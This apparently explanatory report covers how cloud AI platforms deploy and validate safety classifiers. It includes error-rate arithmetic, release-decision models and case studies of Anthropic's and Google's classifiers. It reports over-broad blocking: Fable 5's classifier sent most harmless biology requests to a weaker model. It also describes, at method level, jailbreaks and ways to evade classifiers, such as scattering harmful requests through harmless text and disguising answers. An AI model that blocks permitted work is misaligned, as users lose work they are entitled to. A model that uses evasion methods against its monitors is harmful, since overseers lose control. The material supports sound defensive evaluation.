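# Deploying unvalidated AI safety mechanisms on commercial cloud platforms

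## Safety mechanisms on cloud AI platforms and what validation means

A cloud AI platform lets a business send text, images or documents to an AI model on someone else's computers and pay for what it uses. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft runs Microsoft Foundry, and Google runs the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which grew out of its older Vertex AI service (Dooskin, *Securing the Agentic Era*, April 2026). All three offer models from several developers, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

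A safety mechanism is anything added to an AI system to keep its behaviour within intended limits, whether in training, alongside the model or in later monitoring. Developers, cloud platforms and customers all add them. Companies often turn on a new mechanism for paying customers before anyone has measured how often it makes mistakes. How much that matters depends on where the mechanism sits in the system, who can observe it, and what kind of evidence its maker has.

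### From the application to the answer

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant on Bedrock that answers its staff's questions about claims. The model does not run on the developer's computers. AWS, in *Data protection*, describes keeping a deployment account for each developer in each region, copying the developer's software into it, and giving the developer no access. An employee's question then goes through these steps:

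1. The insurer's application assembles the prompt from the employee's question, the insurer's standing instructions to the model and perhaps part of a claim file. The insurer can already act here, for example by masking names and account numbers, a step that Google Cloud, in *Safety (Responsible AI)*, describes for its own platform.
2. The platform checks whether the account may use the model at all. A request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, fails with an error unless the customer has agreed to data retention and possible human review, according to AWS's *Data retention*.
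3. Input filters read the prompt. Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's configurable set of filters, tests the prompt against all the customer's policies in parallel. If one of them blocks it, the employee gets a prewritten message and Bedrock discards the model's run, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* sets out.
4. The model produces an answer, and its training shapes what it will and won't write. The developer may also have attached its own classifier, which can stop the request or send it to another model.
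5. If the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a database search, the model proposes an action and then reads the result. Microsoft offers checks on both the action and the result in Foundry, though both are still on trial.
6. Output filters read the answer, then pass it on unchanged, mask part of it or replace it.
7. The employee sees the answer. The platform or the developer may keep a copy of the exchange for later analysis.

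Not every platform has every check. Google's configurable content filters, for instance, check only answers, not prompts. Streaming, where the user sees words as the model produces them, also weakens the check at step 6. The gateway from Redpanda, an outside vendor, sits between a customer's application and the model and holds each batch of streamed text until a filter clears it. If a later batch fails, the gateway ends the stream, but the user has already seen the earlier batches.

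### Four kinds of mechanism

To make a training change, the developer trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, such as declining to help with a weapon. This alters the model's internal numbers, so there is no separate part to inspect or switch off afterwards, and a change aimed at one topic can affect answers on another. The safety behaviour built into Google's Gemini models is an example. Google Cloud recommends its default settings, which combine that behaviour with some fixed filters, for work where the customer expects no malicious input, and warns that motivated attackers may still get through.

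A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful. Fable 5 launched with a new set of them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's description of them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. A flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in what is called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the automatic server-side fallback is unavailable on Foundry, so the customer's application must resend the request itself.

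Rule and logic checkers test a model's answer against explicit rules. The simplest is a list of forbidden words. AWS sells a far more elaborate one, Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a customer's written policy into formal rules and the model's answer into statements in the same logic, then tests whether the two agree. If the insurer's policy requires storm claims within 60 days and the assistant tells an employee that a claim on day 75 qualifies, the checker can prove the contradiction. The proof covers only the translated statements, so a wrong answer can still pass if the English was mistranslated into logic.

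Monitoring covers many requests together, usually after the answers have gone out. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says storage is needed because sophisticated misuse can consist of many harmless-looking tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that examines one exchange and discards it will miss the pattern. This monitoring cannot recall an answer, but it can lead the platform to question the customer or suspend the account.

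Sellers and buyers use the phrase "alignment framework" loosely for all four. In research, alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend, which best fits a change to the model's training. In a sales document, the phrase may equally mean a word filter that an outside vendor or the customer has put in front of a model neither of them built. Adding safety mechanisms to another company's model is routine. AWS, in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, advertises Guardrails for use with OpenAI and Google models as well as those on Bedrock, and Google offers its screening service, Model Armor, to customers of other clouds. A buyer therefore learns very little from a claim about an "alignment framework" until the seller explains which layer the framework occupies.

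### Who can see and change what

The model developer controls the model's training and sets conditions on its use. Anthropic designates its Fable models as Covered Models, which AWS (2026) says are subject to extra data retention, safety review and access policies wherever customers use them. The developer can also have a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users' access to Fable 5, citing a US export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026).

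Whether the developer can read the traffic depends on the platform. The entries below come from the AWS documentation already cited, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's Foundry documentation.

| Model and platform | Prompts and answers in storage | Who may review them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS; Anthropic receives nothing |
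| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All, for up to 30 days | Google; the customer must also share the data with Anthropic |
| Claude models on Azure infrastructure in Foundry | Includes content that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models in Foundry | A sample, after signs of abuse | Microsoft; OpenAI receives nothing |

The difference within Foundry arises because Anthropic runs Claude there, while Microsoft runs the OpenAI models. These arrangements also change quickly. In June 2026 AWS required customers of certain models to allow sharing with the developer. It now describes that setting as legacy and says it shares no content with developers. Anthropic is introducing a scheme that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data, and any flags go to the customer's staff. On Bedrock, customers eligible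 for the scheme have zero retention until the end of 2026.

The platform runs its own filters and can change them. AWS updates the models behind Guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing. An insurer that tested its filters in March may therefore be running different ones in June, even if it hasn't changed its settings.

Customers choose the filters and their thresholds, within limits. On Foundry, only customers with Microsoft's approval may turn off the main content filters for models that Microsoft sells directly. Customers can also remove protection accidentally. If a customer gives a Foundry agent its own controls, they entirely replace the underlying model's controls, and if the new set has none for tool calls, nothing scans those calls. Customers have access to their own traffic but may have no record of it, because Bedrock's logging is off by default. In *Designing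 trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, AWS asks customers who receive an abuse report to acknowledge it within 24 hours and examine their logs, which is hard if they never turned logging on.

An outside vendor sees whatever text the customer routes through its product. It can block or alter that text, but it cannot change the model and may not know when the developer changes it.

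### What counts as validation

Validation is evidence, gathered under conditions like those of real use, that a mechanism does what its maker claims at a stated error rate. An error is either a miss, which is a harmful request or answer that the mechanism lets through, or a false positive, which is a harmless one that it blocks or alters. A maker has to report both, since a filter that blocks everything has no misses. Much published material does not meet this standard. For example, Google Cloud describes misses as "extremely rare" when a second Gemini model acts as the filter, but gives no rate.

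People often confuse three claims about a safety mechanism: that it works on a benchmark, on real traffic, and against people trying to defeat it. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others.

AWS says that Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content and that Automated Reasoning checks identify correct answers with "up to 99%" accuracy. Alongside these figures, AWS doesn't name a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known right answers) or give a false-positive rate, and "up to" suggests the best case. The insurer cannot tell from either figure how these mechanisms will handle its staff's questions about burst pipes.

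According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the fallback triggers in under 5% of sessions in real traffic. That figure doesn't show how often the classifiers are right to act. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that a writer who typed "What is protein?" the day after launch got the weaker model. This is only one anecdote, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. A cut of that size suggests that many of the original blocks stopped requests Anthropic was willing to answer.

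Performance against determined opponents is a separate question, because they adapt to the safety mechanisms they meet. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past these mechanisms. Anthropic also said at launch that its testing had found no universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then reported a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. Both statements may be true, since a universal jailbreak would have to work across many kinds of request. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic and its partners were still drafting a standard definition of "universal jailbreak" after the incident, which makes the original claim hard to check.

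Anthropic reports that its replacement classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier blocks one known technique, but much weaker evidence that it will block new ones. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", but that assessment has no error rate and reaches the public through the company being tested. Separating a classifier from the model does not establish that it is robust either. Fable 5's classifiers were separate systems, as are Google Cloud's configurable filters, which Google Cloud describes as robust against jailbreaks because they form an independent layer.

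### How an unvalidated mechanism does harm

- Misses let harmful material through, and on Bedrock AWS holds the customer responsible for the content its application generates.
- False positives stop legitimate work, as with Fable 5's replacement classifier, which Anthropic admits flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.
- Outages spread from the mechanism to the application, because a gateway such as Redpanda's rejects any request that it cannot finish checking, even when the model itself is working.
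- Changed model behaviour can spoil a customer's results without warning, which is what critics feared when Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development invisibly, a plan it dropped a day after launch.
- New data collection can put a customer in breach of its own confidentiality rules, and Microsoft balked at Fable 5's original terms, which PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* gives as 30 days' storage on every platform and up to two years for flagged content.
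- False assurance leads a customer to rely on protection it does not have, as when someone adds to a Foundry agent a control that Microsoft does not yet support for agents and that therefore never takes effect.

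## Testing a safety mechanism before release

Before a company releases a safety classifier, it can estimate how often the classifier will make mistakes, how much it will slow down answers and how much it will cost to run. These estimates depend on the requests used in the test, which usually differ from the ones customers send.

### Counting errors

If a cloud platform handles 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it receives 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would, on a typical day, catch 95 harmful requests, miss 5 and block about 50,000 harmless ones.

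| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | missed ÷ all harmful | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| False positive rate | harmless but blocked ÷ all harmless | 50,000 ÷ 9,999,900 = 0.5% |
| Precision | caught ÷ everything blocked | 95 ÷ 50,095 = 0.19% |
| Refusal rate | everything blocked ÷ all requests | 50,095 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.5% |

Only about one in every 527 blocked requests was harmful, even though the classifier caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked only 0.5% of harmless ones. Harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produced far more wrong blocks than correct ones. If the classifier had caught all 100 harmful requests, its precision (the share of blocked requests that were harmful) would still have been about 0.2%. For half of its blocks to be correct at a 95% catch rate, it could wrongly block only about 1 in 105,000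 harmless requests.

The harm from low precision depends on what the platform does with flagged requests. Refusing them all would wrongly turn away 50,000 people a day, but most of those people would never notice if the platform instead sent their requests to a slower, more careful second check. If that check clears 99% of the harmless requests it receives and stops 95% of the harmful ones, it blocks about 500 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones a day. Precision rises to 15%, but five more harmful requests get through. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may well misclassify the same requests.

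Companies tend to publish the refusal rate because they can count refusals on live traffic without deciding which requests were harmful. When harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate is nearly the same as the false positive rate. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests the mechanism misses.

Added delay is the response time with the mechanism minus the response time without it. The average can hide long delays on a small share of requests. If a second check takes 400 milliseconds but runs on only 5% of requests, the average delay is 20 milliseconds, but those requests are delayed by the full 400. Streamed answers need a separate figure for the wait before the first word. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper on classifiers that guard against questions about weapons of mass destruction, treats both uninterrupted streaming and a short wait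 for the first word as conditions for deployment. Computing cost is the cost of running the checks divided by the cost of running the model alone.

### Why a single measure misleads

A classifier that blocks nothing has no false positives. That sounds too silly to happen in practice, but Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, reports a case. Li studied software that either labels a security alert with a type of attack or leaves it to a human analyst. Let A be the share of alerts on which the software acts, and Q the share of those actions that are wrong. The share of all alerts that it mislabels is then

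R = A × Q.

A guarantee that R stays below 1% holds even if the software acts on just under 1% of alerts and gets every one of them wrong. It also holds if the software never acts. In one training run, Li's classifier met its error target without labelling a single alert. This did not recur when Li retrained the classifier, so the failure may be rare, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

Li's remedy is to set a minimum for the share of alerts the software acts on (A) as well as a maximum for the share it mislabels (R). If the software must act on at least half of all alerts and may mislabel at most 5% of all alerts, then at most 10% of its actions can be wrong. A safety classifier shouldn't have to block half of all traffic, so its minimum would more naturally apply to the share of known attacks it catches.

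Miss rate and false positive rate also trade off. A classifier usually gives each request a score, and its maker picks the threshold above which a request counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so both rates must be measured at the same threshold. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5% to refusals on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations, with looser limits on two harder sets.

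### How many tests are enough

Suppose a classifier stops every one of n test attacks. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If there are no misses, 300 tests support a claim that the miss rate is under 1%, and 3,000 tests support a claim that it is under 0.1%. A single miss raises the 3 to about 4.7, so 300 tests would then support only a claim that the rate is under 1.6%.

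The same rule applies to false positives, but the target rates are much lower, so the samples have to be larger. To support a false positive rate under 0.05%, a company needs 6,000 harmless requests without one wrong block. Sharma and colleagues reported that their improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, reports that this rise was not statistically significant. The sample is therefore compatible with no rise or with one twice as large.

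The rule assumes independent tests, but the attacks in a test set are seldom independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one test than to 300. In Anthropic's automated evaluation, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Software had generated these attacks by combining a limited set of known tricks, and all of them targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by setting aside 5,681 attacks built from tricks that the classifiers had not been trained on. That makes the result more convincing, but its error bars should still be wider than they would be for 10,000 independent tests.

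### Opponents who adapt

A miss rate measured before release holds afterward only if future attacks resemble the tests, and attackers search for methods the tests left out. Suppose 1 in 10,000 attack methods gets past a classifier. A company that tries 3,000 methods at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work, and may then correctly report a miss rate under 0.1%. An attacker who automates the search finds a working method, uses it for every request and perhaps publishes it. The miss rate against people who use that method is close to 100%.

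Before releasing a safety mechanism, companies pay skilled people to look for ways around it, a practice called red teaming. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimate that 183 actively took part. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every question in the field. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An automated grader counted an answer if it had at least half the detail of the one the same model gave without safeguards. The testers knew how the system was built and usually got one retry after feedback.

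The testers worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs calibrated against their own reports. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model with safeguards to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. In the first five days nobody got answers to all eight questions, so the 3/n rule would have given a tiny upper bound on the rate of complete success. In the last two days four people succeeded, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

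The public test was easier to beat than the earlier exercise because participants could check their answers against an automated grader as they went, which real attackers can't do, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have patched them. Even so, a clean result from one group of experts did not predict what a new group would find a few weeks later.

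Expert testing is still worth paying for, because it measures how much work a bypass takes, which a fixed test set can't. It also finds faults outside the classifier. Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to the software around the classifier, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this. The testers also exploited the grader, for example by getting very long answers that scored well but weren't much use, so some of the successes were weaker than they looked.

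On his weblog, Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the goal itself. He thought that a jailbreak which worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose universal jailbreaks because a non-expert who is following a long technical process needs good answers at almost every step and can't tell which answers are wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model:

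- With an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step with 95% probability.
- With the classifiers, the attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer (95% success) and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one (50% success), so each step succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.
- Over 50 steps, their simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold in the chance of finishing.

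The conclusion depends heavily on the number of steps. For a five-step task, the same figures give (0.77 ÷ 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.35, a reduction of only about threefold. Real people also try again after a failed step, whereas in the model one failure ends the attempt. Willison's objection is therefore strong for short tasks and weaker for long ones.

### From prototype to production: Constitutional Classifiers

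The system that withstood the paid programme was unfit for customers because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. On the platform with 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean 4.4 million refusals a day.

Its design combined an input classifier, which read the user's prompt, with an output classifier, which read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. This version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

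That figure covers chemical weapons alone. Under the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, which is a fairer comparison with 44% and still far lower. However, the paper's evidence has a gap because the paid testers attacked the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks and replays of old ones.

The improved classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate is based on Anthropic's list prices and the length of 1,000 sampled exchanges, not on measurements from its servers. Inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all of the extra cost came from processing the input a second time.

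A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two weaknesses of this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, and the output classifier, which never saw the prompt, might find nothing wrong. Disguising answers makes them less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such method and to 32.3% under another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

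They rebuilt the system in three steps:

1. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This makes disguises easier to spot but costs 50% more than the old pair.
2. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a better one. Since the cheap classifier refuses nobody, it can afford many false alarms.
3. A linear probe takes over the cheap classifier's job. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the main model already produces while it writes, so it costs almost nothing. In the researchers' example from an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

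The probe has to score an answer before the model has finished it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average its score over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word can't trigger a block, and give most weight to the places where its harm score is highest. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

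The next table compares the four systems. A "serious bypass" is a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
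| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the 2025 design still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the production system would add less than 1%. This is only a rough inference, because the classifiers in the two papers differ.

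Cunningham and colleagues' system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for their own build of the 2025 design on production traffic. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, a drop of almost 90%, but that comparison isn't like for like. Their system refuses slightly more often than the two-stage system.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial in shadow mode, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic and recorded their decisions without acting on them. The trial covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At the same rates, a platform with 10 million requests a day would send 550,000 of them to the second classifier and refuse 5,000. Shadow mode is a good way to count refusals before they affect users. It can't count the harmful requests the classifiers miss, because nobody knows which unflagged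 requests were harmful. It also can't show how attackers will respond once the system starts blocking them.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, much less than on the 2025 prototype, and found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours and did not get answers to all eight questions. With one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, the 4.7/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.024 per thousand. That is higher than the measured rate for the 2025 design, so the data can't establish that the production system is the most robust of the four. Anthropic also changed the contest between rounds, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward to $35,000. The evidence that all three later systems did better than the old one is stronger.

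The two-stage system also shows that clean test results can be incomplete. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got the system to answer all of the programme's questions, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote but leave it out of their table of bypass rates. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also attacked versions of the system, but the published rates come from Anthropic's own programme.

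### When production inputs differ from test inputs

Ordinary customers can also defeat a classifier by sending inputs of a kind missing from its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long prompts made by surrounding requests with large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

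| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Peak-score probe | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
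| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a filter | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The first four probes perform similarly on short prompts, but on long ones some flag harmless prompts while others miss attacks. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, never flagged a harmless long prompt, but it missed almost nine out of ten long attacks. A company that measured only false alarms would have ranked it first. Despite those misses, the researchers' combined error score for this probe, a weighted average over all the test sets, is only 3.53%, compared with 2.04% for the best detector.

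The averaging probe fails because a harmful passage of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt and barely changes the average. The peak-score probe is prone to false alarms on long prompts because it acts on the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, and every extra token is another chance of a high score. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such score 59% of the time.

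Kramár and colleagues settled on averaging scores within a ten-token window, sliding the window along the prompt and keeping the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. Using long prompts to train the attention probe worked about as well but made training 22 times more expensive, which matters for a team that has to retrain whenever the model changes.

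Google also chose its thresholds on the assumption that attacks are rare. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of misses and 25 times the weight of false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They trained every probe from 100 random starting points and kept the copy that did best on a separate set of prompts, because copies of the same design varied considerably. A test result therefore applies only to the copy tested, and a company that retrains a probe has to test it again.

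One study combined a probe with a larger model, as Anthropic did. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and refers uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of requests referred, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. The study also reports that such a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

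The researchers solved the problem of long prompts, but their sliding-window probe still missed 26% of conversations that turned harmful over several turns, even though its training had included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, and the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. Google has nevertheless put probes informed by this work into Gemini products. The published error rates come from assembled test sets, not live traffic, so Anthropic's month in shadow mode is better evidence of what customers will experience, at least for refusals.

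Inputs also differ between customers. The sliding-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.71% of harmless security questions that looked like attacks. An insurer whose staff ask about claims would see a rate near 0.7%. If a fifth of a security company's requests were harmless questions that looked like attacks and the rest were ordinary short requests, its false positive rate would be 0.2 × 6.71% + 0.8 × 0.7% ≈ 1.9%, nearly three times as high with the same probe and threshold.

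## Deciding whether to release before testing is complete

Tests before release usually leave some error rates uncertain, especially the miss rate. The company must decide whether to release the mechanism now or keep testing, and that decision depends on what protection its customers will have in the meantime.

If the model is already in service, the new mechanism is an extra layer, and customers keep their existing protection while the company continues testing. Sometimes, though, the company considers the model too dangerous to release without the mechanism. In that case, nobody can use or misuse the model while testing continues.

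### The two comparisons

Releasing an extra layer early is worthwhile if

harm prevented during the remaining test period > cost of false positives + harm from new misses + expected cost of reversal.

The expected cost of reversal is the chance that the company will have to withdraw the mechanism, multiplied by the cost of withdrawing it. New misses are harmful requests that get through only because of the change. If an insurer puts a second filter behind its existing one, the second filter itself causes no new misses, because a request that passes both would have passed the old filter anyway. New misses appear when the mechanism replaces an older one, or when staff stop checking answers because they trust the filter.

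Releasing a model early, with the mechanism as a condition of release, is worthwhile if

value of earlier access > cost of false positives + harm from all misses + expected cost of reversal.

Every harmful request that the safety mechanism misses counts against releasing the system, because nobody could have sent that request without the release. The only exception is harm that attackers could have done just as easily with other tools.

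All figures in this example are invented. Suppose again that a platform receives 100 harmful requests a day and wrongly flags about 50,000 harmless ones, and that finishing the tests would take another 60 days. Each flagged request goes to a weaker model, which costs the user 20 cents in lost quality. A withdrawal would cost $2 million and has a 10% chance of happening. Over 60 days, the false positives cost $600,000 and the expected cost of withdrawal is $200,000, for a total of $800,000.

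Suppose first that the classifier is an extra layer. The existing model answers all 100 harmful requests a day, and each does $1,000 of harm on average, or $6 million in total over 60 days. A classifier that stops a share c of these requests prevents $6 million × c of harm, so early release is worthwhile if c is above about 13%. The company can be badly wrong about the miss rate and still decide correctly, but it has much less room for error on false positives. If each false positive costs $2 instead of 20 cents, the total cost rises to $6.2 million, which is more than the $6 million a perfect classifier would save.

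Now suppose that the same classifier is the condition for releasing a more dangerous model, and that 60 days of earlier access are worth $30 million. If the miss rate is m and each miss does H dollars of harm on average, early release is worthwhile if

$30 million > $0.8 million + 6,000 × m × H,

which means that m × H must be below about $4,900.

| Average harm per miss | Highest acceptable miss rate | Clean independent tests needed to support it |
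|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4.9% | about 62 |
| $1 million | 0.49% | about 620 |
| $10 million | 0.049% | about 6,200 |
| $1 billion | 0.00049% | about 620,000 |

The last column uses the 3/n rule. False positives now hardly affect the result, since making them ten times as harmful lowers the acceptable miss rate by less than a fifth. The decision depends on the miss rate and the harm from each miss, the two numbers the company knows least about. A biology classifier might miss a student's idle question or a real step towards a weapon, so estimates of the average harm could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

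The example also shows why a company might knowingly release a crude classifier. One that flags 5% of traffic instead of 0.5% would cost an extra $5.4 million over the 60 days, but if each miss does $1 million of harm, cutting the miss rate by one percentage point would save $60 million.

Both comparisons count everyone's gains and losses, but a company that considers only its own will tend to release too early. It collects the revenue from an early launch, while its customers bear much of the harm from false positives and the victims of misuse bear most of the harm from misses.

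### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's biology classifier was a condition of release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software because it thought its safeguards were too weak for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public version less than three months later. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted.

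Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on its tests of the two models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having that ability. The higher one is for models that can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success.

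One of the tests behind this concern involved adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models outperformed software built specifically for protein problems, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

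Anthropic's earlier models had classifiers that blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, and it had not yet built a classifier that could separate dangerous research from ordinary biology with much precision. It therefore blocked nearly the whole subject, and when Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, most biology and chemistry requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic wrote that day that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

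Anthropic was open about the classifier being unfinished. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back as testing continued.

A false positive is less disruptive when the flagged request goes to a weaker model than when it is refused outright, but how much less depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers automatically and the user sees a notice about the switch. A business that calls Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface gets no automatic fallback by default. It receives a refusal and a category of reason, and must either opt in to the fallback or write code to resend the request. The same classifier error may therefore be a small annoyance in the app but stop work altogether in a company's software.

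The classifier also checks everything else the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An insurer's employee could therefore trigger a biology block by attaching a medical report to an injury claim. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another block because the original material is still in the conversation.

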